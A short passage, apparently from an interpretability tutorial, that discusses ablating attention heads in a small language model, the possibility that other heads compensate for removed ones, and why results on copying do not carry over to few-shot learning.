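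If removing the heads barely changes the loss, other heads may be compensating, so the researcher should remove larger groups before rejecting the prediction. Even a clear success would apply only to copying. The model in the running example is too small and too briefly trained to test few-shot learning. A claim about few-shot learning would need a separate experiment in a larger model, with FV heads left in place and the answers kept out of the prompt.
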